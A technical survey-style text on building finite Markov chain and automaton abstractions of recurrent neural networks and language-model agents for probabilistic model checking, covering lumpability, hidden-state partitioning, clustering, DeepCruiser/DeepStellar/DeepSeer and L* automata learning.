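# Finite Markov models of recurrent networks and language-model agents

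## Markov chains, neural sequence models and the map between them

A finite Markov model of a neural network is a small substitute for the network, made up of a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each of the others at the next step. Researchers fit such models to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items, and to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as running code or sending email. The work combines probability theory, which supplies the chains and the rules for simplifying them, with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

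Analysts usually want a probability for a whole run, such as the probability that a controller ever steers off the road or that, at some point in a long task, an agent deletes a file it should have kept. Measuring the risk of a single step is not enough, because small risks add up and the risk at each step depends on what has already happened. Running the system many times gives an estimate, though a poor one when the event is rare. For a finite Markov chain, solving a set of linear equations, one per state, gives the probability. Nobody can write down such a set for the network itself, because describing its state at each step may take thousands or millions of real-valued coordinates.

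So the analyst groups those conditions. A concrete state is the full internal condition of the system at one step, and an abstract state is a group of concrete states that the finite model treats as one. With a few dozen or a few thousand abstract states, the equations become easy to solve. Whether their solution is informative about the network depends on the grouping.

### Chains and the questions put to them

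Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) as a set of states, a starting state, a matrix P and a labelling. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, so each row of the matrix sums to 1. The labelling marks states with properties such as "unsafe". A state in which the process ends loops to itself with probability 1. The chain has the Markov property, which means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and not on earlier ones.

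Suppose an agent has three states: working, finished and unsafe. At each step from working, it stays there with probability 0.7, moves to finished with probability 0.24 and moves to unsafe with probability 0.06. The other two states are final. Let x be the probability of ever reaching unsafe from working. The agent moves to unsafe on the next step with probability 0.06. With probability 0.7 it stays in working, where, by the Markov property, its probability of ever reaching unsafe is still x. Hence x = 0.06 + 0.7x, which gives x = 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, so a 6% risk at each working step produces a 20% risk over the whole run.

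Larger chains work the same way, with one unknown per state. Katoen, in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, writes the system as x = Ax + b, where A holds the transition probabilities among the states that have not yet reached the target but still can, and b holds their probabilities of hitting it in one step. The system has exactly one solution. Katoen's example is a 13-state chain that simulates a six-sided die by tossing a fair coin. Although a run can loop among the intermediate states for any number of tosses, four equations give the probability of rolling a four as exactly 1/6. To find the probability of reaching the target within k steps, the analyst makes the target states final and multiplies by the transition matrix k times. In the three-state chain, the risk is 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.102 within two steps and about 0.194 within ten.

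Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is the usual language for such questions. Its formulas combine state labels with "and" and "not", and bound the probability of events over time. The formula P≤0.1 [F unsafe] holds in a state if the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from there is at most 0.1. Replacing F with G changes "eventually" to "always", and F≤20 means "within 20 steps". In the working state of the example, P≤0.1 [F unsafe] is false and P≤0.25 [F unsafe] is true.

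Probabilistic model checking automatically determines whether a chain satisfies a formula, or computes the probability that the formula holds. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe its complexity as linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the number of states. They stress that the analysis is exhaustive and numerically exact, unlike simulation. However, the results are exact only for the chain, and may be wrong for the system if the chain models it incorrectly. PRISM and Storm are the best-known general-purpose tools. They benefit greatly from regular structure in the chain. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on chains of more than 10¹⁰ states.

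A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice to a DTMC. In each state the agent picks one of the available actions, and the distribution over next states depends on that action. Suppose the working agent above also has a cautious action, which keeps it working with probability 0.8, finishes with probability 0.19 and goes wrong with probability 0.01. If it always acts cautiously, its risk of going wrong is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 per run. Fixing a policy, the rule that picks the actions, turns the MDP into a DTMC (Gross, 2026, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*). A model checker can also leave the policy open and compute the range of risk over all policies, which here is 0.05 to 0.2. This is useful when the choices are made by a user or an attacker whose behavior is unknown.

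A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose states the observer cannot see. Each state has its own distribution over visible symbols, and the observer sees one symbol per step and must infer the states from the symbols. The sequence of symbols need not itself be a Markov chain.

### What counts as the state of a network

The simplest recurrent network fits in two equations, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give as

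hₜ = g(Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ)

yₜ = softmax(Vhₜ)

The vector xₜ is the input at step t, and hₜ is the hidden vector. Training sets the matrices U, W and V. The function g is nonlinear, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. In a language model, yₜ is the distribution over the next word. The network retains information about earlier inputs only in hₜ₋₁, which can in principle hold information from the start of the sequence. A model with a fixed five-word window has no access to the sixth word back.

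When the network generates text by sampling a word from yₜ and taking that word as its next input, the distribution of hₜ₊₁ depends only on hₜ. The hidden vector therefore follows a Markov chain, but on a continuous space, so a model checker cannot list its states. If inputs come from outside the network, such as from a road or a user, the concrete state has to include whatever produces them, or the model has to treat them as choices, as an MDP does.

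Most large language models today are transformers, which have no single hidden vector of this kind. At each step, a transformer takes the context window (the text so far, up to some maximum length) and computes a distribution over the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) define a language model as a function from strings to distributions over tokens, and text generation as a DTMC whose states are strings.

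This chain is faithful to the model but far too large to check in full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two tokens of output already allow 10¹⁰ strings, as many states as in the Bluetooth chains but without the protocol's regularity. Gross and colleagues' tool LLMChecker prunes the chain by following only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability or a maximum number of branches. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state. The Gemma model reached a share of 0.9 with three tokens on average, which makes short outputs checkable. Pruning alone is not enough for long outputs, because three branches per step still give about 3.5 billion strings at 20 tokens, and if each step keeps just 90% of the probability, those strings hold only 0.9²⁰ of it, about 12%.

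An agent has more state to track than a language model alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system in which a language model selects and sequences actions from a predefined set of tools to reach a goal. In a typical loop, a surrounding program assembles a prompt from the task and the record so far, the model generates an action, and the program executes it and adds the result to the record for the next round. Many agents also write notes to a store outside the context window and retrieve them later. The concrete state therefore consists of the context window, the stored memory, and the condition of every file, account or device that the tools can access. If the state omits a file that the agent changed 40 steps ago, two situations described by the same state may continue differently.

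Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software engineering tasks take more than 100 and autonomous research assistants more than 500. They considered exhaustive model checking infeasible for the longer runs because the number of states grows exponentially with plan length. This growth explains the interest in grouping states.

### The abstraction function and when it is safe

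An abstraction function assigns every concrete state to one of finitely many abstract states. It can cluster hidden vectors that lie close together, or it can use a fixed list of n true-or-false questions, which gives at most 2ⁿ abstract states. The second method is called predicate abstraction. *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety monitor for agents, gives an example from a household task. One abstract state covers every situation in which the agent is in the kitchen and the stove is off, regardless of the rest of the house or the agent's memory. The stove came on in 31 of 184 recorded moves out of that state, so the fitted chain gives that transition a probability of 31/184, or about 0.17.

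Anyone can fill in such a table for any abstraction function by counting the moves between groups and dividing each count by its row total. The rows will sum to 1, so the result looks like a Markov chain whether or not the grouped process behaves like one.

Split the states of a Markov chain into groups, and let the grouped process be the sequence of groups the chain visits. The split is strongly lumpable, a condition that goes back to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, if for every pair of groups G and H (including G = H), all states in G have the same total probability of moving into H in one step. The grouped process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if the split is strongly lumpable (Chakraborty 2026, *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*). *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls a chain weakly lumpable if the grouped process is Markov for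 at least one starting distribution.

Lumpability requires only that states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group, so they can differ in other ways. In a four-state chain from Chakraborty, the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. State 1 often moves to state 2, but state 2 never moves to state 1, and the two leave for different members of the other group. All four states leave their group with probability 0.5, so a two-state chain with every transition probability equal to 0.5 gives the exact probabilities of the sequence of groups.

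Symmetry is one source of lumpable groupings. Chakraborty's main example is the Ehrenfest urn, in which N numbered balls lie in two urns and each step moves one ball, picked at random, to the other urn. Recording which balls are in each urn takes 2ᴺ states, while recording only the number in the left urn takes N + 1. The count is still a Markov chain because its chance of rising or falling depends only on the current count. For 100 balls, this reduces about 10³⁰ states to 101 without changing predictions about the count.

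If we record only whether the left urn is more than half full, the Markov property fails. An urn with exactly half the balls can become more than half full on the next move and an empty one cannot, yet both fall in the group "not more than half full". *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) points out that some groupings of the same chain are Markov and others are not, depending on which property of the system the observer tracks. This is awkward for safety work, where the property of interest, such as whether the agent has leaked a file, is chosen first and the grouping has to preserve it.

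Searching for a good grouping by brute force is impractical. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that the number of possible partitions explodes combinatorially, even for chains of moderate size. Ten states already allow 115,975 groupings, and 20 allow about 5 × 10¹³. The requirement is also very strict for a neural network, since every hidden vector in a group would have to give the same probability of moving to each group next. Chakraborty remarks that a generic partition does not meet the condition, and there is no reason to expect that a cluster of hidden vectors will.

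### A merger with the right average and the wrong tail

A three-state chain is enough to show how much harm a failure does. State C always moves to A. State A moves to C with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. State B stays put with probability 0.9 and moves to C with probability 0.1. C can represent an agent planning its next action, A a tool call that usually returns at once, and B a cycle of failed retries.

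Merging A and B into a single abstract state X, "waiting for a tool", violates lumpability, because A leaves X with probability 0.9 and B leaves it with probability 0.1. An analyst could still fit the merged chain by counting transitions in a very long trace. Over the long run, the process spends a third of its time in each of the three states, because every visit to C leads to one step in A, and one in ten of those steps leads to B, where the process stays for ten steps on average. Half of the steps in X are therefore in A and half in B, so the fitted exit probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

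Some of the merged chain's predictions are correct. Its exit probability of 0.5 implies a mean stay in X of 2 steps. The true mean is also 2, from one step in A plus a one-in-ten chance of ten more in B. Both chains spend two thirds of their time in X, and both return to C with probability 1.

The merged chain underestimates the probability of long stays in X. Suppose the process has just moved from C to A. To remain in X for the next 20 transitions, the true chain must move from A to B and then stay in B for the other 19, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0135. The merged chain gives 0.5²⁰, or about 0.000001, which is too low by a factor of roughly 14,000.

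| Further steps in X after entry, at least | True chain | Merged chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 0.0135 | 0.00000095 |

The merged chain overstates the chance that the agent is still waiting after up to three further steps, and increasingly understates it from four steps onwards. Checking only short stays would therefore suggest that the model's estimates are conservative.

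A model checker can test the requirement that the process, from the moment of entry, returns to C within 20 steps with probability at least 0.99, written P≥0.99 [F≤20 C]. The merged chain satisfies this requirement, with a probability of 0.999999, but the true chain violates it, with a probability of 0.9865. The model checker and the counting are both correct, and a longer trace would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

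Grouping A and B into X breaks the Markov property because the probability of leaving X depends on the previous state. If the process was in C one step ago, it is now in A and leaves X with probability 0.9, but if it was already in X, it is now in B and leaves with probability 0.1. No starting distribution fixes this, since every run eventually passes through C and produces both kinds of history, so the chain is not even weakly lumpable for this grouping. The sequence of Xs and Cs is the output of an HMM in which A and B emit the same symbol. One step of memory would restore the Markov property in this example, because "X after C" and "X after X" identify A and B. With hidden vectors or an agent's stored notes, nobody knows beforehand how many steps of memory would be enough.

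## Partitioning the hidden states of a recurrent network

The hidden vector of a recurrent network ranges over a continuous space, so an abstraction function has to divide that space into finitely many regions. Researchers first tried this around 1990 on small networks trained to recognize formal languages, where they could compare the result with a known deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA reads a string one symbol at a time, has exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and accepts the string if it stops in an accepting state. DFAs recognize the regular languages. One example is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row, for which a DFA only needs to count the current run of 0s.

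### Intervals and reachable cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide each hidden neuron's range of 0 to 1 into q equal intervals. With N neurons this makes qᴺ cells, and each cell is a candidate state. Their test networks had eight neurons, which gives 6,561 cells for q = 3 and 100 million for q = 10.

The algorithm explores only the cells that the network can reach. It starts from the initial hidden vector, whose cell becomes state 1, feeds in each symbol in turn and finds the cell of the resulting vector. It draws an arrow to that cell and, if the cell is new, makes it a state and adds it to the queue. The search stops when every state has an outgoing arrow for every symbol. States where the output neuron exceeds 0.5 are accepting, and a standard minimization step then merges states that accept the same continuations. In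 a worked example with two neurons and nine cells, the search ends without reaching all nine, and the minimized automaton accepts exactly the strings without three consecutive 0s.

Several hidden vectors can fall in the same cell, and the algorithm follows only the one that arrived first. This is safe if the others would have moved to the same cells as the first. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on when recurrent networks behave as finite-state machines, explicitly requires that, for each input symbol, the network carry every point of a region into the same region. Strong lumpability is the probabilistic counterpart, requiring that the probability of moving to a given region be the same from every point in the starting region.

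Different values of q can produce different automata from the same network, even after minimization. To find out how to choose among them, Omlin and Giles generated strings from a random 10-state DFA, trained 25 networks on each of five training sets, and extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. They discarded any automaton that misclassified a training string. Of the remaining automata, the one with the smallest q always had the fewest states and usually generalized best. After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000. The smallest consistent automata misclassified 0.02%, while the other consistent automata misclassified 4.41%. With only 50 training strings, the smallest automata had no significant advantage over the others.

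An automaton extracted from a network can recognize the language more accurately than the network does. Omlin and Giles attribute the network's errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get longer, and an automaton's states do not drift in this way. This is useful for learning the language but a defect for verifying the network, because the automaton omits most of the errors under investigation.

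### Kolen's objection and the replies

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that the extracted machines can be illusions. In automata theory, two conditions of a system are the same state only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. A partition of the hidden space groups vectors because they are close together now, but in some networks nearby vectors later move apart. Kolen built a network with three hidden units whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit, and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the output boundary. After fifty steps, they had spread over the whole region that the network's states move through.

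Using finer cells only delays the separation of states that start in the same cell. One of Kolen's smaller examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Two points 0.001 apart are about half the interval apart after nine steps, and making the cells a thousand times narrower delays this by only ten steps.

Kolen also argued that the kind of machine depends on the observer. Suppose a point moves around a circle at constant speed and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of "right" and "left" whose lengths differ by at most one. Across all speeds, these runs form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because the second run must be about as long as the first, which can be any length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion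 produces a language in a still more complex class.

With a uniformly random starting number and a cut at 0.5, the doubling rule produces a sequence of halves that behaves exactly like tosses of a fair coin. A two-state Markov chain therefore describes the sequence perfectly, even though the rule itself involves no chance. With the cut at 0.4, the probability of moving from the upper region to the lower one depends on the previous region. It is 1/2 if the process has just come from the lower region and 1/4 if it was already in the upper one. Counting transitions would give 1/3, which is wrong in both cases. Chaos of Kolen's kind therefore rules out an exact deterministic automaton but allows a probabilistic one, provided that the cuts are in the right places.

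He did accept extraction when an engineer uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network. The smallest automata of Omlin and Giles suit that purpose.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal DFA. If the network performs the computation robustly, the automaton can be extracted by dividing the hidden space into fine enough intervals. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, showed that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the computational power of analog systems, including neural networks, to that of finite automata. Neither result establishes whether a particular trained network is performing a finite-state computation or how fine the intervals must be.

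Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test of whether a network is equivalent to a finite automaton. They first split a lattice of points in the hidden space into accepting and rejecting points, and then kept splitting any group whose members the next symbol would send to different groups. If the network is equivalent to a finite automaton, the splitting should stop at the same machine however fine the lattice is. Otherwise, the machine should keep growing as the lattice gets finer. They tried the test on two-neuron networks they had trained on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages used as a standard benchmark.

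| Network | States, 200 × 200 lattice | States, 500 × 500 lattice | Minimal automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, on first fitting its data | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, on first fitting its data | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

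Networks 2, 3 and 7 had learned their training strings, but even after 10,000 rounds of training, the machines extracted from them kept gaining states as the resolution increased. Kolen's worry was therefore justified for three of seven very small networks trained on very simple languages. Between one round and the next, network 4's weights moved by only 0.004, but its extracted machine shrank from 2,564 states to 4. The hidden vectors of network 5 formed no visible clusters, yet the procedure found a seven-state machine, so finite-state behavior does not require visible clusters.

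Blair and Pollack did not claim that their method is efficient in higher dimensions, where such a lattice would be enormous. Other researchers also split hidden states by behavior instead of distance. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied an algorithm of this kind to a network that predicts the next word, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built the automaton by querying the network. Sometimes no partition is necessary. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that if a network maps enough different input histories to the same hidden vector, the distinct vectors form a finite set of states, and the automaton read from them is exact.

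### What trained networks store

Casey's theorem suggests that a well-trained network should contain the minimal automaton. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, looked for it in networks trained on about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They ran each network and its automaton on the same strings and trained a classifier, called the decoder, to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden vector.

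The decoders were not very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Even an oversized nonlinear decoder never reached zero error on its training data, which suggests that the hidden vectors for different automaton states overlap. Michalenko and colleagues then repeatedly merged the pair of automaton states whose merger most improved decoding. A few mergers usually raised accuracy to 90%. Any merger makes decoding easier because it leaves fewer states to tell apart, but the chosen mergers helped more than random ones.

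Many of the mergers made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, states merged when they stood for the same position in the string. The networks therefore seem to store a coarser version of the minimal automaton.

When an automaton's states are merged, the same symbol can lead from one state to several others, and the merged automaton accepts every string that the original accepts and possibly more. A clean cluster in a network's hidden space may therefore have several outgoing arrows for the same symbol, even when the task has a small exact automaton. This branching is a reason to attach probabilities to the arrows.

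### From recorded runs to transition probabilities

Trying every symbol from every state is practical for an alphabet of 0 and 1 but not for speech or English text. For those, researchers run the network on data and build the model from what they observe. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) did this for DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recognizer, whose hidden state has 2,048 coordinates.

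Du and colleagues ran the network on a random fifth of its training data and recorded the hidden vector at every step, which produced about 44 million vectors containing about 90 billion numbers. To reduce the number of dimensions, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and kept the top k directions. They divided the recorded range along each direction into m equal intervals, forming a grid of mᵏ cells, and labeled each vector with its cell. Each speech recording thus became a sequence of cells, and they estimated the transition probabilities by counting moves between cells. They also sorted the inputs into groups and counted separately for each group, which makes the model an MDP with the input as the action.

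With k = 3, they tried four grids:

| Intervals per direction (m) | Cells in the grid | Cells visited in training | Share visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 55% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 41% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 32% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 26% |

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of directions, k. Ten directions with ten intervals each would make 10 billion cells, and splitting each of the 2,048 original coordinates into two intervals would make more than 10⁶¹⁶. Storing only the visited cells saves memory but does not add data for estimating the transitions between them. The finest grid in the table has about 69 billion ordered pairs of visited cells, nearly 1,600 times the number of recorded vectors.

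Keeping k at 3 avoids this growth by discarding 2,045 directions. Principal component analysis chooses directions by how much the vectors vary along them, regardless of how much those directions affect the output. If the network stores an important yes-or-no fact as a small shift along a low-variance direction, the projection can erase it, and dividing the remaining directions into more intervals will not recover it.

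In the finest grid, 736,894 cells contained no training vector, and a new input can produce a vector that falls in one of these cells or outside the recorded range. The fitted model has no transition probabilities for such vectors, so it cannot predict the next state. An analyst can add a catch-all state for unfamiliar vectors, but the model then treats them all alike, even though they are likely to be the ones that matter most.

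### Coverage and adversarial inputs

The empty cells are useful to software testers. DeepCruiser was designed to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. Its measures include the share of cells visited by the training data that the tests also visit, and the share of nearby empty cells that the tests reach.

Du and colleagues tested whether the cells reflect important differences between recordings by making 100 altered versions of each of 100 recordings, with small changes such as added noise or a different speed. They scored each version against its original by dividing the number of cells that both visited by the number that either visited. More than 90% of the versions scored at least 0.3 on the coarsest grid, while more than 85% scored 0.1 or less on the finest. In a similar test on recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly, altered versions with more transcription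 errors tended to share fewer cells with the original, and the pattern was clearer on finer grids.

Du and colleagues take this as evidence that tests which reach new cells are more likely to expose errors. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a heavier distortion would both move the network through different cells and make the speech harder to transcribe. To show that coverage itself matters, a study would have to compare alterations of equal strength. In a separate experiment, twelve hours of automatic test generation raised the coverage of training cells from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest. The relative gain was much larger on the finest grid, but more than two thirds of its training cells remained unvisited.

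*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019), the same group's next framework, models the network as a plain DTMC. It adds two measures of how similar two abstract traces are, and uses them to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. *DeepStellar* covers four networks for image classification and speech recognition. In a demonstration on three networks, the detectors identified adversarial inputs with 97% accuracy. This result is good evidence that attacks change the sequence of cells. It provides little evidence that the chain predicts the network's long-run behavior, since a detector only needs the traces of normal and attacked inputs to differ. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020), a later system from the group, refines its partition step by step instead of fixing it beforehand.

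### Clusters in place of a grid

Clustering sets the boundaries between states according to where the hidden vectors lie, whereas a grid spaces them evenly. The most common method, k-means, places K centers, assigns each vector to the nearest one, and adjusts the centers to reduce the squared distances between the vectors and their centers. Every possible vector then belongs to one of K states, whatever the dimension. Clustering remains in use, for example in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which applies it to hidden vectors to build machines that turn one string into another.

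With clustering, the difficulty becomes choosing K, the number of clusters. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) tested k-means on the Tomita languages and found that a small K can force vectors that belong to different states into one cluster. The same input then leads from that cluster to more than one next cluster. The result can also depend on the network's initial hidden vector, so *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) repeated each extraction with several initial vectors and several values of K.

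*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a tool that helps programmers debug text classifiers, keeps the principal components but replaces DeepStellar's grid with a Gaussian mixture. This model treats the recorded vectors as draws from several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own center, size and orientation, and assigns a vector to the distribution most likely to have produced it. Unlike k-means, it can represent long, thin clusters. Wang and colleagues replaced the grid because new vectors can fall outside all its intervals and because mᵏ states are too many to display. Their tool uses 40 states for networks with 256-dimensional hidden vectors.

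On three text-classification tasks, the abstracted models gave the same prediction as the network for 99%, 97% and 85% of the test data. These figures need a baseline for comparison because the labels can be very unbalanced. In the toxicity task, 92,062 of the 100,000 training sentences had the same label, so a one-state model that always gives the same answer might also agree with the network most of the time.

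The mixture solves the problem of unknown cells only formally, by assigning a state to every vector, even one unlike anything in the training data. The chain then continues with the probabilities of the ordinary vectors in that state. A grid would have shown that the vector was unusual. An analyst can still detect such a vector by checking whether it is improbable under every component of the mixture.

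### Clusters as an alphabet

The methods so far treat each cell or cluster as a state of the chain, so the next step depends only on the current cluster. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this assumption. It treats the clusters as letters, turns each run into a word that ends with the network's classification, and learns a probabilistic automaton from these words. Each state of the automaton stands for a group of histories whose last letter is the current cluster, so the next step can also depend on earlier clusters.

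The algorithm starts with a tree of all recorded beginnings of words, with a count at each node. In the paper's example, 80 of 100 traces begin with a. Of these, 50 continue with another a and 30 with b, so the probabilities after a are 0.625 and 0.375. The tree reproduces the data but doesn't generalize beyond it. To generalize, the algorithm merges two nodes only if they end in the same letter and their probabilities for every possible continuation are close enough. The allowed difference shrinks as the counts grow.

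This helps with the earlier three-state chain, in which A and B both appear as X. Given enough traces, the merging test separates the history C, X from the history C, X, X, even though both end in X, and so recovers A and B. The method still assumes that histories fall into a manageable number of groups and that there is enough data to distinguish the groups.

To classify a text, Dong and colleagues run the network on it, assign each hidden vector to a cluster, and follow the sequence of clusters through the automaton. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability of ending at each verdict. For one film review, the probability of "positive" was 0.8463. The automaton does not replace the network as a classifier, because it needs the network to process the text first.

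On two collections of film reviews, the automata agreed with the networks on 89% and 96% of texts. Another method, which turns clusters directly into the states of a deterministic automaton, agreed on 64% and 62%. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of using history, because the other method also keeps only the most frequent transition. A plain Markov chain on the same clusters would have been the natural control.

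Dong and colleagues also used the automata to detect adversarial texts. They reasoned that an attacker changes a text just enough to cross the decision boundary, so the automaton's classification should be less decisive. They measured detection by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Depending on the network and data, this ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 with two clusters and from 0.84 to 0.93 with eight. Because the detector measures confidence, the network's own output probabilities would be a useful comparison.

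The size of each automaton shows how much history the method found beyond the current cluster. With two clusters, the smallest possible automaton has five states: a start, two verdicts and one state per cluster. All the automata reported for two clusters had five states, so they were ordinary Markov chains on the clusters. With ten clusters, the minimum is 13. The automaton for a network that checks whether parentheses balance had 13 states, while those for the two film-review networks had 48 and 1,505. The largest came from only 3,730 training reviews, and agreement with the network sometimes fell as clusters were added. Dong and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm failed to converge on a concise model.

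## Learning an automaton by querying the network

Clustering groups hidden vectors by location, but Kolen objected that a state in automata theory depends on what can follow. Two strings can instead be put in the same class if every continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarizes, a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many of these classes, and the classes are the states of its minimal automaton. An algorithm can therefore find the states by testing continuations, without examining hidden vectors.

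Dana Angluin introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, L*, in 1987. It relies on a "teacher", which *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) defines by the two types of query it can answer. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether a given string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it submits an automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

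### L* on a two-symbol language

To learn the language from the earlier example, strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row, L* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and the cell holds 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. L* treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state until a new column makes their rows differ.

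The table starts with the empty prefix, its one-symbol extensions 0 and 1, and the empty suffix. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all in the language, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 000. L* then makes 0, 00 and 000 main prefixes and adds a row for each of their one-symbol extensions.

The table is now inconsistent. The empty prefix and 00 have equal rows, but adding a 0 turns them into 0, which is in the language, and 000, which is not. L* adds the suffix 0 as a column, which separates the two. The empty prefix and 0 still have equal rows, but adding a 0 turns them into 0 and 00, whose rows now differ. L* therefore adds the suffix 00:

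| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions 1, 01, 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extensions 0000, 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four main prefixes have different rows, so each becomes a state. Every extension has the same row as one of them, which determines the transitions. For example, 01 has the same row as the empty prefix, so reading a 1 after a 0 leads back to the start state. This is the minimal automaton, and the second equivalence query confirms it. Without the counterexample, L* would have stopped at one state. The run takes 19 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

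### Equivalence queries to a network

Running a network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate them by comparing L*'s automaton with a second one. They build the second automaton by partitioning the network's hidden space, starting with a single region, and searching it as Omlin and Giles did.

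The two automata read the same strings in parallel. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so its states all behave differently, and each region should correspond to only one of them. If two strings reach the same region but different L* states, some suffix makes L*'s automaton classify the extended strings differently, while the partition's automaton classifies them the same way. At least one automaton must be wrong, and running both extended strings through the network shows which. If L*'s automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If not, the region is too coarse, and a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a wide-margin boundary, splits it in two.

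Each disagreement of this kind adds only one region, however long the hidden vectors are. The first split instead cuts along ten coordinates at once, because a very coarse partition too easily matches a tiny, wrong automaton.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine because the network itself classified the string. However, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. In 36 of 54 experiments on random regular languages, the method recovered the training language exactly. Once, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

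Weiss and colleagues compared their method with random sampling on two networks that recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Each extraction had 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Deepest correct nesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | Refined partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Refined partition | 99.98% | 8 |
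| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store. Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognize them correctly only up to some nesting depth, and nearly every counterexample let L* extend its automaton by one more level. Random strings rarely contain deep nesting. For the GRU, random sampling found two counterexamples, the second after 33 seconds, while the partition method found ten, taking at most 11 seconds for each.

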